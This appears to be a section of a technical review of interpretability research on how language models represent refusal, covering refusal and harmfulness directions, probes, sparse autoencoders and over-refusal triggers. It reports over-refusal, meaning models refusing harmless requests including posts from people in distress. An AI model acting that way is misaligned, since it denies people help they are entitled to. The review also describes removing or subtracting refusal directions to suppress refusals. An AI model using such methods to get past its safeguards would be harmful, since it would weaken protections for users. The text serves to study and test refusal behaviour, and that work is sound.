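In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal, which had coincided in the groups of requests used by Arditi and colleagues. To do this, they used harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, comparing the activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the chat template, just before the response.

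At the last token of the request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. Harmless requests that the model later refused grouped with other harmless requests, and harmful requests that it later answered grouped with other harmful ones. At the last token of the template, the activations grouped instead by whether the model would refuse.

The template tokens also affect whether the model refuses. When Zhao and colleagues left out the tokens that normally follow the request, Llama 3's refusal rate for harmful instructions fell from 96% to 58.9%. A tester who forgets the template may therefore measure a much lower refusal rate than users would see.

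Zhao and colleagues then computed two directions from mean activations. For the harmfulness direction, they subtracted the mean for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones, at the last token of the request. For the refusal direction, they subtracted the mean for answered requests from the mean for refused ones, at the last token of the template. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, yet adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the highest refusal rates were 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

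Zhao and colleagues designed a "reply inversion task" to tell the two effects apart. After a request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, they added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that treats the request as harmful should therefore say "Certainly", a word that would normally begin a helpful answer. The table shows the usual result of steering.

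| Direction | Added to a harmless request | Subtracted from a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | "No" changes to "Certainly" | "Certainly" changes to "No" |
| Refusal | Stays "No" | Stays "Certainly" |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm. The refusal direction usually did not, although it produces refusals of ordinary requests.

The second row of the table proves little by itself, because a vector with no effect would also leave the answers unchanged. But when Zhao and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction from harmless requests, the models tended to say "Certainly". The direction therefore affects the response, probably by making negative words more or less likely whatever the question. Zhao and colleagues similarly conclude that the direction mainly encodes surface-level signals of refusal.

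### What this means for over-refusal

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, over-refusal can happen in two ways. A model may represent a harmless request as harmful and refuse it for that reason, or it may represent the request correctly and refuse anyway. To find out which happens, Zhao and colleagues gave each request a harm score at its last token, averaged over all layers:

harm score = similarity to the average harmful request − similarity to the average harmless request

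In a sample from Llama 2, harmless *XSTest* requests that the model had refused scored clearly below zero, so the activations represented them as harmless. Zhao and colleagues think this supports the idea that superficial features of wording can trigger a refusal.

This explanation does not cover every case. Zhao and colleagues also used the harm score as a classifier, with positive scores meaning harmful. Of the harmless requests that each model had refused, it classified 100% as harmless for Llama 2, 91.6% for Qwen2 and 78.5% for Llama 3. More than a fifth of Llama 3's over-refusals therefore involved requests whose activations had positive harm scores.

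A model that represents harmless requests as harmful needs better training on what counts as harm, while one that represents them correctly but still refuses them needs training on when to refuse. A tester can use the harm score to pick out refusals for review, since a refused request with a low score may well be an over-refusal. But the score cannot replace a person's judgment, because many harmful requests had low scores too. Among harmful requests that the models had answered, it correctly classified only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2.

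Over-refusal can be serious when someone is asking for support. Without special instructions, Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 20.9% to 28.4% of the posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, depending on the collection. Goel and colleagues built their refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out any that mentioned suicide or self-harm. The direction still predicted which posts a model would refuse.

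They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen refused post scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ones give 1. The AUROC was 0.73 to 0.90 for Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models seem to refuse people in distress through the same mechanism that makes them refuse harmful requests.

Goel and colleagues caution that this does not show the models interpret the posts as harmful requests. A harm score at the last token of each post would help settle the question, but the researchers read activations only at the last token of the whole prompt.

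When they suppressed the refusal direction, both models almost stopped refusing the posts outright, but a judge flagged more of the responses as risky in five of six comparisons. Many responses did not acknowledge the risk of suicide. The instructions that clinicians had helped write reduced both refusals and risky responses.

### Linear probes

A difference in means uses only the centres of the two groups and ignores how the activations spread around them. A linear probe takes the spread into account. It is a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations how much weight to give each number:

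probability of refusal = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If w · h + b is above zero, the probability is over 50% and the probe predicts a refusal.

The probe and the difference in means can give different predictions for the same request. In the two-number example, suppose that requests with a high second number also tend to have a high first number, whether or not the model refuses them. A first number of 2.6 is then normal for a request whose second number is 4. A probe might learn the weights 1 and −0.8 and the constant −1.2, which give the request at (2.6, 4) a score of 2.6 − 3.2 − 1.2 = −1.8, or a refusal probability of about 14%. The projection score predicted a refusal for this request.

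Kazei found a large difference of this kind in the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B, where the difference-in-means direction and the probe's direction were 63 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of about 0.45). The direction also depends on which tokens are used. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports directions for harmful intent in 12 models. At the same layer, the direction from the last token was nearly perpendicular to the one from the highest values across all tokens. A tester who reports "the refusal direction" therefore has to say how they measured it. These differences are also relevant to whether a model has several refusal directions.

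In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for each of seven models with public weights. Each probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would refuse. They trained each probe on 1,000 responses that WildGuard had labelled as refusals or answers. The AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996. For the two models they timed, running the probe took 3.7 milliseconds per 100 prompts once the model had processed them.

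These scores are probably a little too high, because Howard and colleagues calculated them on the same 500 prompts they had used to choose the layer. The prompts were also all clearly harmful or clearly benign, which makes them easier to separate than requests near the refusal boundary.

The probes could still save a tester much of the work of going through a long list of topics. Howard and colleagues set a probe score threshold for each model, below which they were confident the model would answer. Depending on the model, between 41% and 55% of the 500 prompts fell below the threshold, and the model refused at most one of them. They chose the thresholds on these same prompts to keep missed refusals rare, so a tester should check the miss rate on new prompts.

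A classifier with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the threshold a tester needs. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* gives the example of a classifier for harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.94. When its threshold was set to wrongly flag only 1% of harmless requests, it caught just 30% of the harmful ones. As with a judge's errors, false alarms matter most when refusals are rare.

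Howard and colleagues' probes predict a model's response at a temperature of zero. In ten attempts per prompt at a temperature of 2, models gave at least one coherent answer to between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts they had refused at zero. So even when a probe confidently predicts a refusal, some users may still get an answer.

The probe detects a refusal before the model has generated any of its words. To find the layer where the wording appears, Howard and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that turns the activation at an intermediate layer into a ranking of possible next tokens, as if that layer were the last. They applied it to 17 refusals from Qwen2.5 7B that all began "I'm sorry, but I". The word "sorry" first reached the top of the ranking at layer 22 or 23 of 28. They note that this does not locate the point where the model decides to refuse.

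### A probe may be reading the topic

A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on last-layer activations to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on new requests from the same datasets, but many failed almost completely on other datasets. The accuracy of one probe for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% on requests from the same datasets to 0.5% and 0.4% on two new sets of harmful requests. It correctly labelled 94.6% of a new set of harmless requests, so it was labelling almost every unfamiliar request as harmless.

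Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of requests and keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The new requests were harmless, but the probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of them. Accuracy rose to 83% to 100% after GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests, which showed that the probes had learned typical phrasings of harmful requests. They had also learned trigger words, since they wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in *XSTest*. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without access to the model, did nearly as well as the probes on data similar to the training data.

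The problem is somewhat different for a refusal probe than for these harm probes. If a model refuses requests because they contain the word "kill", a probe that reacts to "kill" predicts the refusals correctly. But the tester could have predicted them from the text alone, and so has learned nothing new about the model from its activations.

Kazei measured how much the activations add by comparing his probes with classifiers that saw only the question. The task was to tell refusals from wrong answers on 784 factual questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the text-only classifiers had strong clues, because all 147 refusals concerned events after the model's training data ended and nearly every such question named a year. The probe still beat the best text-only classifier by 7.4 percentage points. The advantage was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama result is within the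 noise, though a probe for the same model gained 18 to 25 points on two other sets of questions. Few studies of probes include such a comparison, and a probe's high accuracy is hard to interpret without one.

The refusal decision is especially likely to be confused with the request's topic. In another experiment, Howard and colleagues tested whether they could identify the kind of harm a request involves from a single activation in Qwen2.5 7B. They used only harmful prompts, 10,583 for training and 982 for testing, in ten overlapping categories such as violence, privacy and controlled substances. At layer 22, the AUROC averaged over the categories was 0.937, ranging from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. When they shuffled the labels before training, the average was 0.497, no better than guessing.

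The shuffled control rules out the possibility that the readout is finding patterns in noise, but it doesn't show that the readout detects anything beyond vocabulary. The average was already 0.903 at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, and the remaining layers added only 0.034. Much of the information about the category is therefore probably in the words themselves, and a probe may be detecting only the topic.

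If most refused requests in a refusal probe's training data are about weapons and most answered ones are about cooking, the probe can score well by recognising requests about weapons. It will then predict refusals for harmless questions about weapons in museum collections. A better training set has refused and answered requests on the same topic, so that the probe can't use the topic to tell them apart.

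Steering can help separate a request's topic from its harmfulness. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) tests directions for 11 categories of harm by adding them to harmless prompts. In all three models tested, the directions for two categories, "hate, harassment and violence" and "adult content", did the most to make the prompts appear harmful to the model. Several others had almost no effect, so they seem to represent mainly the topic. A probe could still use those directions to recognise a category.

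### Open libraries

Several free Python libraries give access to activations. They use hooks, small functions that run whenever the model finishes a given step and can copy or change the result. TransformerLens gives the internal parts of many models the same names, so a researcher can reuse code from one model on another. Arditi and colleagues used TransformerLens for their early experiments and two general-purpose libraries, PyTorch and Hugging Face Transformers, for the main ones.

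NNsight lets researchers write ordinary code that reads or changes a model's activations at chosen points while the model runs. It works with most PyTorch models. The same code can run remotely on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service based at Northeastern University that hosts large models with public weights. Researchers who lack the hardware to run such models can therefore still do white-box tests, but only on the models NDIF hosts.

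Testers using these libraries still have to make some choices that can change the result. A few numbers in an activation can be much larger than the rest and dominate the score, so Goel and colleagues excluded the five largest at each layer. The tester also has to load the same version of the weights that users get, because a model such as R1-1776 can refuse a topic in its 8-bit version but answer in its 16-bit version.

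## Whether refusal is one mechanism or several

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction and measured it on harmful instructions, but models refuse requests for other reasons too. A tester can measure this direction once and use it to map all of a model's constraints if it accounts for every refusal. If refusals for other reasons involve other directions, a score based on harmful requests will miss some of them.

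### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues measured a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories of request. They drew the requests from *XSTest*, SORRY-Bench, CoCoNot and WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts labelled as harmful or harmless. Seven categories concern safety and content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice. The other four are CoCoNot's non-safety categories, such as incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as a person. For each category, they took the difference in means between 32 requests that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

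The directions were stable even though each sample had only 32 prompts. When Joad and colleagues drew new samples from the same category, the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Directions from different categories were usually much less similar, as these examples from Gemma 2 9B show.

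| Pair of categories | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Help with crimes, hate speech | 0.92 |
| Beyond the model's abilities, no determinate answer | 0.80 |
| General safety (WildGuardMix), professional advice | 0.51 |
| General safety (WildGuardMix), treating the model as a person | 0.23 |
| General safety (WildGuardMix), incomplete requests | 0.13 |

Joad and colleagues describe values of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical. The median of all 55 pairs is 0.57. The safety categories resemble one another more than they resemble the other four categories.

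The average incomplete request and the average harmless one are only 13% as far apart along the general safety direction as they are along the direction for incomplete requests. A threshold on the general safety direction that works well for dangerous requests could therefore miss most refusals of incomplete ones.

Two directions can have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 without sharing a mechanism. For ten of the 11 directions, the researchers subtracted the average of the same pool of harmless requests. If the averages of two groups of refused requests are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, the three points form an equilateral triangle. The angle between the two directions is then 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5. Any two groups spaced this way would give the same result, even if they had nothing to do with refusal.

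The directions might also differ because the categories cover different topics. To check this, Joad and colleagues had a language model label the topic of each request. Every category covered many topics, and all 11 included politics and law. They also rewrote requests to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, then measured the direction again. When they rewrote safety requests as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. But two of the six kinds of rewriting had no such effect, and three changed only four to seven refusals out of 50. So topic is unlikely to explain all the differences, but it may explain some.

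### Different directions with the same effect

Although the directions differ, adding almost any of them makes a model refuse. Joad and colleagues tested this on 200 requests, half of which a model should decline. The next table gives the refusal rates when they added four of the directions to Gemma's activations at three strengths. The first number in each cell is the rate for requests the model should decline, and the second is the rate for harmless ones.

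| Direction added | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% | 98% / 88% |
| Treating the model as a person | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% | 100% / 97% |
| Help with crimes | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Professional advice | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

At the highest strength, the model refuses nearly everything, so similar results there prove little. It is fairer to compare the directions at strengths that produce the same over-refusal rate. The direction for treating the model as a person reached 66% over-refusal at strength 60, where the model declined 100% of the requests it should. The direction for crimes reached 66% at strength 30, where the model declined 98%. The two directions therefore give nearly the same trade-off between correct refusals and over-refusals, but at different strengths.

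However, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect on Qwen 7B at the strength Joad and colleagues chose for that model. The Gemma results also show an unexplained drop in over-refusal, which steering towards refusal should not cause. The researchers built the test set so that Gemma refuses half of the harmless requests without steering, yet at strength 10 it refused only 20% to 29% of them.

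Different directions can have the same effect if they share a part that controls refusal. Suppose an activation has three numbers, and the model refuses whenever the first is high enough. One category's direction is (1, 1, 0) and another's is (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is only 0.5, but adding either one raises the first number by the same amount, and adding enough of either causes a refusal. A direction with a smaller positive first number would also work, but only at a higher strength.

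The choice of direction could affect the wording of refusals. With the direction for treating the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals in a sample of 25 cited the model's own nature or limits, even though the requests were harmful. With the direction for professional advice, all of them cited safety or ethics. The direction for incomplete requests usually made the model respond that it did not understand. The effect was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where the direction for treating the model as a person most often led to refusals on safety grounds.

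A model may also have several separate triggers, each enough to cause a refusal. Adding any of them would then have the same effect, so experiments that only add directions can't show whether there is one trigger or several. Removing a direction is more informative. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction measured on safety refusals from Gemma, at most 15% of the refusals in each safety category remained, but 34% to 45% remained in the other four categories. This suggests that refusals share much of their mechanism, but that something extra is involved when requests are incomplete or impossible.

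However, the results depend heavily on which direction the researchers remove. In another test with Gemma, removing any one of the 11 category directions stopped at most 14.1% of refusals, even though adding any one of them made the model refuse almost everything. So a direction can be enough to cause a refusal without being necessary for ordinary ones.

### Breaking an activation into features

To look for the shared part, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few reusable parts, called features or latents. It works in these steps:

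1. An encoder reads the activation and computes a value for each of thousands of features. It sets most of the values to zero.
2. Each feature has its own fixed direction. A decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds up the results.
3. During training, a program compares this sum with the original activation. It adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the two more alike while keeping few features active.
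4. After training, researchers collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and use them to guess what it represents.

For example, suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The SAE could represent the activation (3, 1) as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), with the second feature inactive. Real SAEs are much larger. The one Kazei used for Qwen3-1.7B represents each activation of 2,048 numbers using 50 active features out of 32,768.

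To find features related to refusal, Joad and colleagues calculated how often each feature was active, or "fired", on two sets of requests:

firing-rate difference = share of refused harmful requests on which it fires − share of answered harmless requests on which it fires

A feature that fires on 30 of 32 refused requests and 4 of 32 answered ones scores 0.94 − 0.13 = 0.81. The score doesn't depend on how strongly the feature fires.

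The researchers ranked each category's features this way and compared the top 1,000. At layer 20 of Gemma, all 11 lists shared 893 features. Two random lists of 1,000 from this SAE's 16,384 features would share about 61. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals have a shared core, plus a smaller number of features specific to a style or subject. Steering with the average direction of a category's top ten features raised refusals and over-refusals together, much as the original directions did. Random sets of features had a much weaker effect.

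The size of the core is less certain. With so few requests, a feature can get a positive score by firing on one refused request, so the lower part of a list of 1,000 may have little to do with refusal. Some of the specific features also seem to represent what the user asked for, since their labels include "visual art request" and "crime how-to requests". They could appear on one list only because that category contains such requests.

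The feature labels are unreliable. A language model labeled one feature as requests with missing input when given examples from all the categories, as malware requests when given examples about crime, and as requests to transcribe attached media when given examples of requests beyond a model's abilities. The feature may respond to something these requests have in common or to several unrelated things.

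Kazei's results show that a feature can fire on refusals without causing them. In Qwen3-1.7B, one feature associated with apologies fired on 97% of refusals to answer factual questions, but strengthening it never produced an apology. Another feature fired on all the refusals and on 49% of the wrong answers. It ranked only fourth in how much more active it was on refusals, but strengthening it made the model begin its responses to all 30 tested questions with a refusal. To explain a refusal, a tester therefore has to change a feature's value and observe the effect, as with a refusal direction.

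### Cones of refusal directions

Joad and colleagues started from different kinds of request. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for vectors by starting with a random one and repeatedly adjusting it until it met two conditions. Adding more of it had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals of harmful requests without changing responses to harmless ones.

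They then extended the search to several perpendicular vectors at once and required every mixture of them to meet the same conditions:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ zero or positive and at least one positive

Here the b's are the perpendicular vectors, and each λ sets how much of one vector goes into the mixture. No λ can be negative, because subtracting a refusal vector works against refusal. With two vectors, the mixtures therefore fill the quarter of a plane between them. Wollschläger and colleagues call such a region a concept cone. They found cones with several dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, so these models have infinitely many refusal directions rather than one.

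Infinitely many directions can trigger refusal through a single mechanism. In the example with three numbers, every mixture of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) raises the first number, and a search for vectors that cause refusals would find them all. Even perpendicular vectors can affect each other, because later layers of the model may combine them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that an intervention on one direction leave the other unaffected across layers. They report that several refusal directions pass this test, which is better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones are.

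Even so, this kind of search finds vectors that can control refusal, and some of them may play no part in ordinary refusals. The search also relied on the older method, because the researchers used a difference-in-means direction to generate the refusals and answers that the new vectors had to reproduce.

Kazei found a similar variety of directions on a smaller scale, obtaining one from a probe, one from an SAE feature and one by directly maximising the probability of a refusal opening. They were 50 to 81 degrees apart, but adding any of them to Qwen3-1.7B's activations had the same effect on how responses began and on how many ended as refusals. A tester who finds a new direction that causes refusals therefore hasn't necessarily found a new reason for refusing.

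Some of a model's refusal mechanism may be inactive during a normal refusal. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found backup features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that stay inactive unless something suppresses earlier features. Reading the model's activations on ordinary requests would not reveal them.

### Over-refusals that depend on the task

Joad and colleagues call one of their 11 categories "over-refusal", but according to the paper's appendix, its direction comes from *XSTest*'s unsafe prompts. In a separate check, they measured a direction from harmless requests that a model had refused. Its average cosine similarity with the direction for harmful requests was only 0.10.

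In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied this difference more closely in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model ordinary tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about chlorine gas or judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". They counted refusals as mistakes because the user wants a translation or a label.

In the middle layers, the activations grouped mainly by task. Translations the model refused were close to those it completed and far from the harmful requests it refused. The average over-refusal direction differed between tasks, and its cosine similarity with the direction for harmful requests was at most about 0.41. One direction captured 79.7% of the variation among the harmful-refusal directions for different tasks, while the over-refusal directions varied along more dimensions.

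Testers may miss many over-refusals if they look for them with a single direction measured on harmful requests. Comparing refused and completed requests separately for each task, such as translation, should find more of them.

The two kinds of refusal still overlap. When Maskey and colleagues suppressed the direction for harmful requests, refusals of those requests fell from 65% to 20%, and over-refusals fell from 55% to 25%. They conclude that this direction is the wrong one to target for over-refusal, because suppressing it reduced correct refusals more. But suppressing it also stopped more than half of the over-refusals, which would be surprising if the two kinds had separate mechanisms.

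The evidence for the claim about tasks is narrow. The main dataset contains only 48 over-refusals, 28 from translation and 20 from sentiment analysis, because the model never over-refused the other two harmless tasks. Maskey and colleagues also trained a probe that distinguished over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests almost perfectly from the first layer, but they acknowledge that it may have detected differences in the datasets' wording.

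### Which parts of the model build the direction

Even a single direction can come from many parts of a model. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the activation. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, tried to find out which of these components produce the refusal direction.

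They first measured how much refusal of harmful requests fell when they removed the direction from the activation at one layer. Then they removed it only from the outputs of selected components before that layer, and dropped components one at a time as long as the effect remained. In four models, 28% to 48% of the components reproduced 88% to 101% of the full effect. In Mistral Small 3.2, these were two attention components and eight MLPs, out of 35 components in total.

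Siu and colleagues repeated the test using only the other components to see whether they mattered. The effect was 1.6% in Gemma 2 2B and 3.3% in Phi-4-mini, but 17.8% in Mistral Small 3.2 and 34.6% in Qwen3 4B. The last two models seem to have more redundancy, so the selected components are enough to account for the effect, but others also contribute.

A third to a half of the components is still a large part of a model, and Maskey and colleagues looked for something much smaller. They replaced the output of one attention head (a subunit of an attention component) with that head's output on a request the model had answered. The most effective heads changed only 3 of 49 over-refusals into answers, so no single head seems to determine whether a model refuses.

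Siu and colleagues traced how a model produces one refusal direction and make no claim about how many others exist. Different groups of components could each produce a different direction, or the same group could produce all of them. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the search with directions for different kinds of refusal and compare the components it selects each time.

### Refusals on factual questions

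A model that declines to name the winner of a recent award may simply lack the information. Kazei studied such refusals in three small models. Qwen3-1.7B's refusals nearly always opened with a phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

When Qwen3-1.7B's activations were pushed away from refusal, the model gave wrong answers to 77% of the questions it had refused, and 93% of its correct answers stayed correct. The direction therefore seems to control whether the model attempts an answer, separately from whether it knows the answer. So when a discovery tool finds a "cannot" refusal, the model is not necessarily withholding information it could have given.

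Kazei didn't test whether this direction is the same as the one for safety refusal, so it may not be a second mechanism. The low similarities in Gemma between safety refusals and refusals of impossible requests suggest that the two directions may differ, but that comparison involved another model and mostly other kinds of request.

The three models also behaved differently. When asked about events after its cutoff, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Qwen3-1.7B declined only about a third and made up answers to the rest. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training. If he is right, a map of one model's refusal features may not apply to another model of similar size.

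### Evidence from small and older models

Training may also affect how many refusal directions a model has. Labunets (2026, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*) studied OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and links its concentrated refusal direction to training examples that begin with the same few phrases. In his experiments, more varied openings spread the changes in activations over more directions. Recent models vary the wording of their refusals more than older ones do, so a single direction may describe refusal in them less well, but one small model is not enough to establish this.

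Most of the other evidence also comes from small models, many of them released in 2024 or earlier. Joad and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about models with 70 billion or more. Wollschläger and colleagues used models of up to 14 billion parameters. The largest model Siu and colleagues tested, Mistral Small 3.2, has 24 billion. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, reports refusal subspaces with several dimensions in Qwen 3, a newer family of reasoning models. He presents this as early work and has not yet established how subspaces found by different methods relate to each other.

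Outsiders cannot repeat these white-box experiments on the leading closed models. Even for large models with public weights, the SAE experiments require a suitable trained SAE, which is expensive to produce. Developers can study their own models. Kazei cites 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which Anthropic's researchers found that the model declined factual questions by default and that features for familiar names suppressed this response. That finding concerns what the model knows and doesn't show whether Claude's safety refusals use the same features.

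## Finding the words and contexts that trigger a refusal

To find what triggers a refusal, a tester changes one part of a request and checks whether the refusal rate changes. This can show whether the cause is a word, the topic, or something the user mentioned about themselves, which a developer needs to know to reduce over-refusals. A crawl or a fixed set of prompts can show that a model refuses questions on a topic, but not which part of a request makes it refuse.

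### Changing one element at a time

Suppose a photographer asks "How should I shoot a wedding party at dusk?" and a model sometimes refuses. A tester who suspects that the word "shoot" triggers the refusal replaces it with "photograph" and keeps the rest of the sentence, the system prompt and the settings the same. Any edit might change the refusal rate a little, so the tester also prepares a control version with "sunset" in place of "dusk". The tester sends each version 50 times, each time in a new conversation. The counts in the table are invented.

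| Version | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 50 | 36% |
| "photograph" instead of "shoot" | 3 of 50 | 6% |
| "sunset" instead of "dusk" | 17 of 50 | 34% |

Replacing "shoot" lowers the refusal rate by 30 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 50 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 50) = 0.076

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 45 points. The control differs from the original by only two points, well within the noise.

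Testing each version repeatedly matters because a single response to each would usually miss the effect. At these rates, the model would refuse the original and answer the "photograph" version 34% of the time (0.36 × 0.94), and it would usually answer both.

A tester who doesn't suspect any particular word may try many replacements and keep the one with the fewest refusals, but this can produce a false trigger. Suppose a model refuses a prompt half the time and none of 20 replacements has any effect. With ten responses to each version, there is still a 68% chance that at least one gets two refusals or fewer, which looks like a drop of at least 30 percentage points. The tester therefore has to retest that replacement with new responses. The tester also has to try it in other sentences, because 50 responses to one question about a wedding show little about how the model treats "shoot" elsewhere.

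### Phrases left over from safety training

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for triggers in the data used to train a model to refuse. A harmful training example also contains harmless wording. For example, a request for a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers, may start with "Can you help me" and mention creating a video. Training a model to refuse this request may also teach it to associate those harmless phrases with refusal. Xue and colleagues use "refusal trigger" only for the harmless wording in harmful training examples.

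They extracted the triggers with GPT-4o in three steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the harmless events in a harmful request.
2. It rewrites the request, changing only what it must to remove the harm.
3. The researchers send the new version to GPT-4o as an ordinary request. If it doesn't answer, they repeat the extraction.

For example, a request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from a filing cabinet "legally and securely".

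Xue and colleagues then trained a version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little, using refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. This training raised the model's refusal rate on the extracted triggers from 3.6% to 71.4%. They also had GPT-4o reword the triggers in three stages, each further from the original. The trained model refused 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4% of the triggers in those three stages.

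Rewording can also make a request sound milder, regardless of the training data. Before the extra training, a Llama 2 model in the same study already refused 22.2% of the triggers but only 3.2% of the most distant rewordings. The training raised refusals by about 45 percentage points for the triggers and 29 for the most distant rewordings, so similarity to the training data seems to explain only part of the final gap between them.

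Xue and colleagues compared the activations of triggers and ordinary requests in a Llama 2 model trained only on refusals. They took user questions from Koala, a public collection, and for each one found the triggers with the most similar activations at the last token, averaging over layers from the 15th onwards. Questions that the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than questions it answered were.

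But this closeness could be a result of refusal instead of its cause. The model refused about 95% of the triggers, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations just before the response group by whether the model will refuse. Two refused requests may therefore have similar activations even if they share no wording. A similar problem affects *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* by Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026). In their plots of Llama 2 7B's activations, harmful requests and harmless look-alikes were separate at layer 13 but overlapped more in deeper layers, possibly because the model was going to refuse both.

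Chen and colleagues have more direct evidence from gradients, which show how a training example would change the model's weights. The gradients for refusing harmful requests are more similar to those for refusing harmless look-alikes than to those for answering the look-alikes. Safety training could therefore push the model towards refusing both kinds of request.

Xue and colleagues' best evidence comes from replacing the harmless examples in the training data, about 22,000 everyday instructions, with 248 examples based on the triggers. The Llama 3 model's refusals of Koala questions fell from 57.2% to 21.1%. When the researchers used reworded triggers instead, the model refused 54.6% or 60.3% of the questions, so the harmless examples helped only if they closely matched the harmful ones. Switching to the trigger-based examples also raised the model's compliance with harmful requests in SORRY-Bench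 from 1.4% to 8.0%.

However, triggers cannot explain all of this model's over-refusals. With the everyday instructions, it also refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, which have little in common with requests about burglary or fraud. Apparently the training had made it refuse almost everything. The extraction method requires the safety training data, so it is mainly useful to developers.

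### A score for every word

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) scored 71,583 English words by how far each one moves a model's activations towards refusal. This required the model's weights but not its training data. They use "fears" to mean only that a word makes refusal more likely. They tested eight models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters: five from the Qwen3.5 family and one each from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families.

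They first added an alarming word, unrelated to the request, to 130 prompts from a harmful set. Every model had answered each of these prompts at least some of the time. Adding the word at the end of the prompt raised refusals by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model.

To turn this effect into a score, Zhang and colleagues first measured a direction in activation space:

1. They made 24 pairs of an alarming word and a neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden".
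2. They added each word to the end of 96 prompts and recorded the activations at the last two tokens before the response.
3. For each prompt and pair, they subtracted the neutral word's activation from the alarming word's. This removes the effect of the prompt itself and of adding any word at all.
4. They averaged the 2,304 differences. The average keeps what the alarming words have in common and cancels most of what is specific to one word or prompt.

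This refusal direction comes from comparing words, whereas researchers usually compare refused requests with answered ones, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether it affects refusals. Adding it to the activations at 1.5 times its normal length raised refusals by 4 to 39 points, while random directions of the same length changed them by at most 2 points.

To score a word w, they added it to 48 harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model tends to refuse and measured how far the activations moved along the direction:

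score(w) = average over the prompts of (position with w − position without w) / s

Here, s is the standard deviation of the positions of OR-Bench's hard prompts, so a score of 1 means that adding the word moves a prompt by one standard deviation.

This is the scoring for Qwen3.5 4B, the model on which the researchers developed the method. Each of the other seven models has its own direction and list, based on eight prompts.

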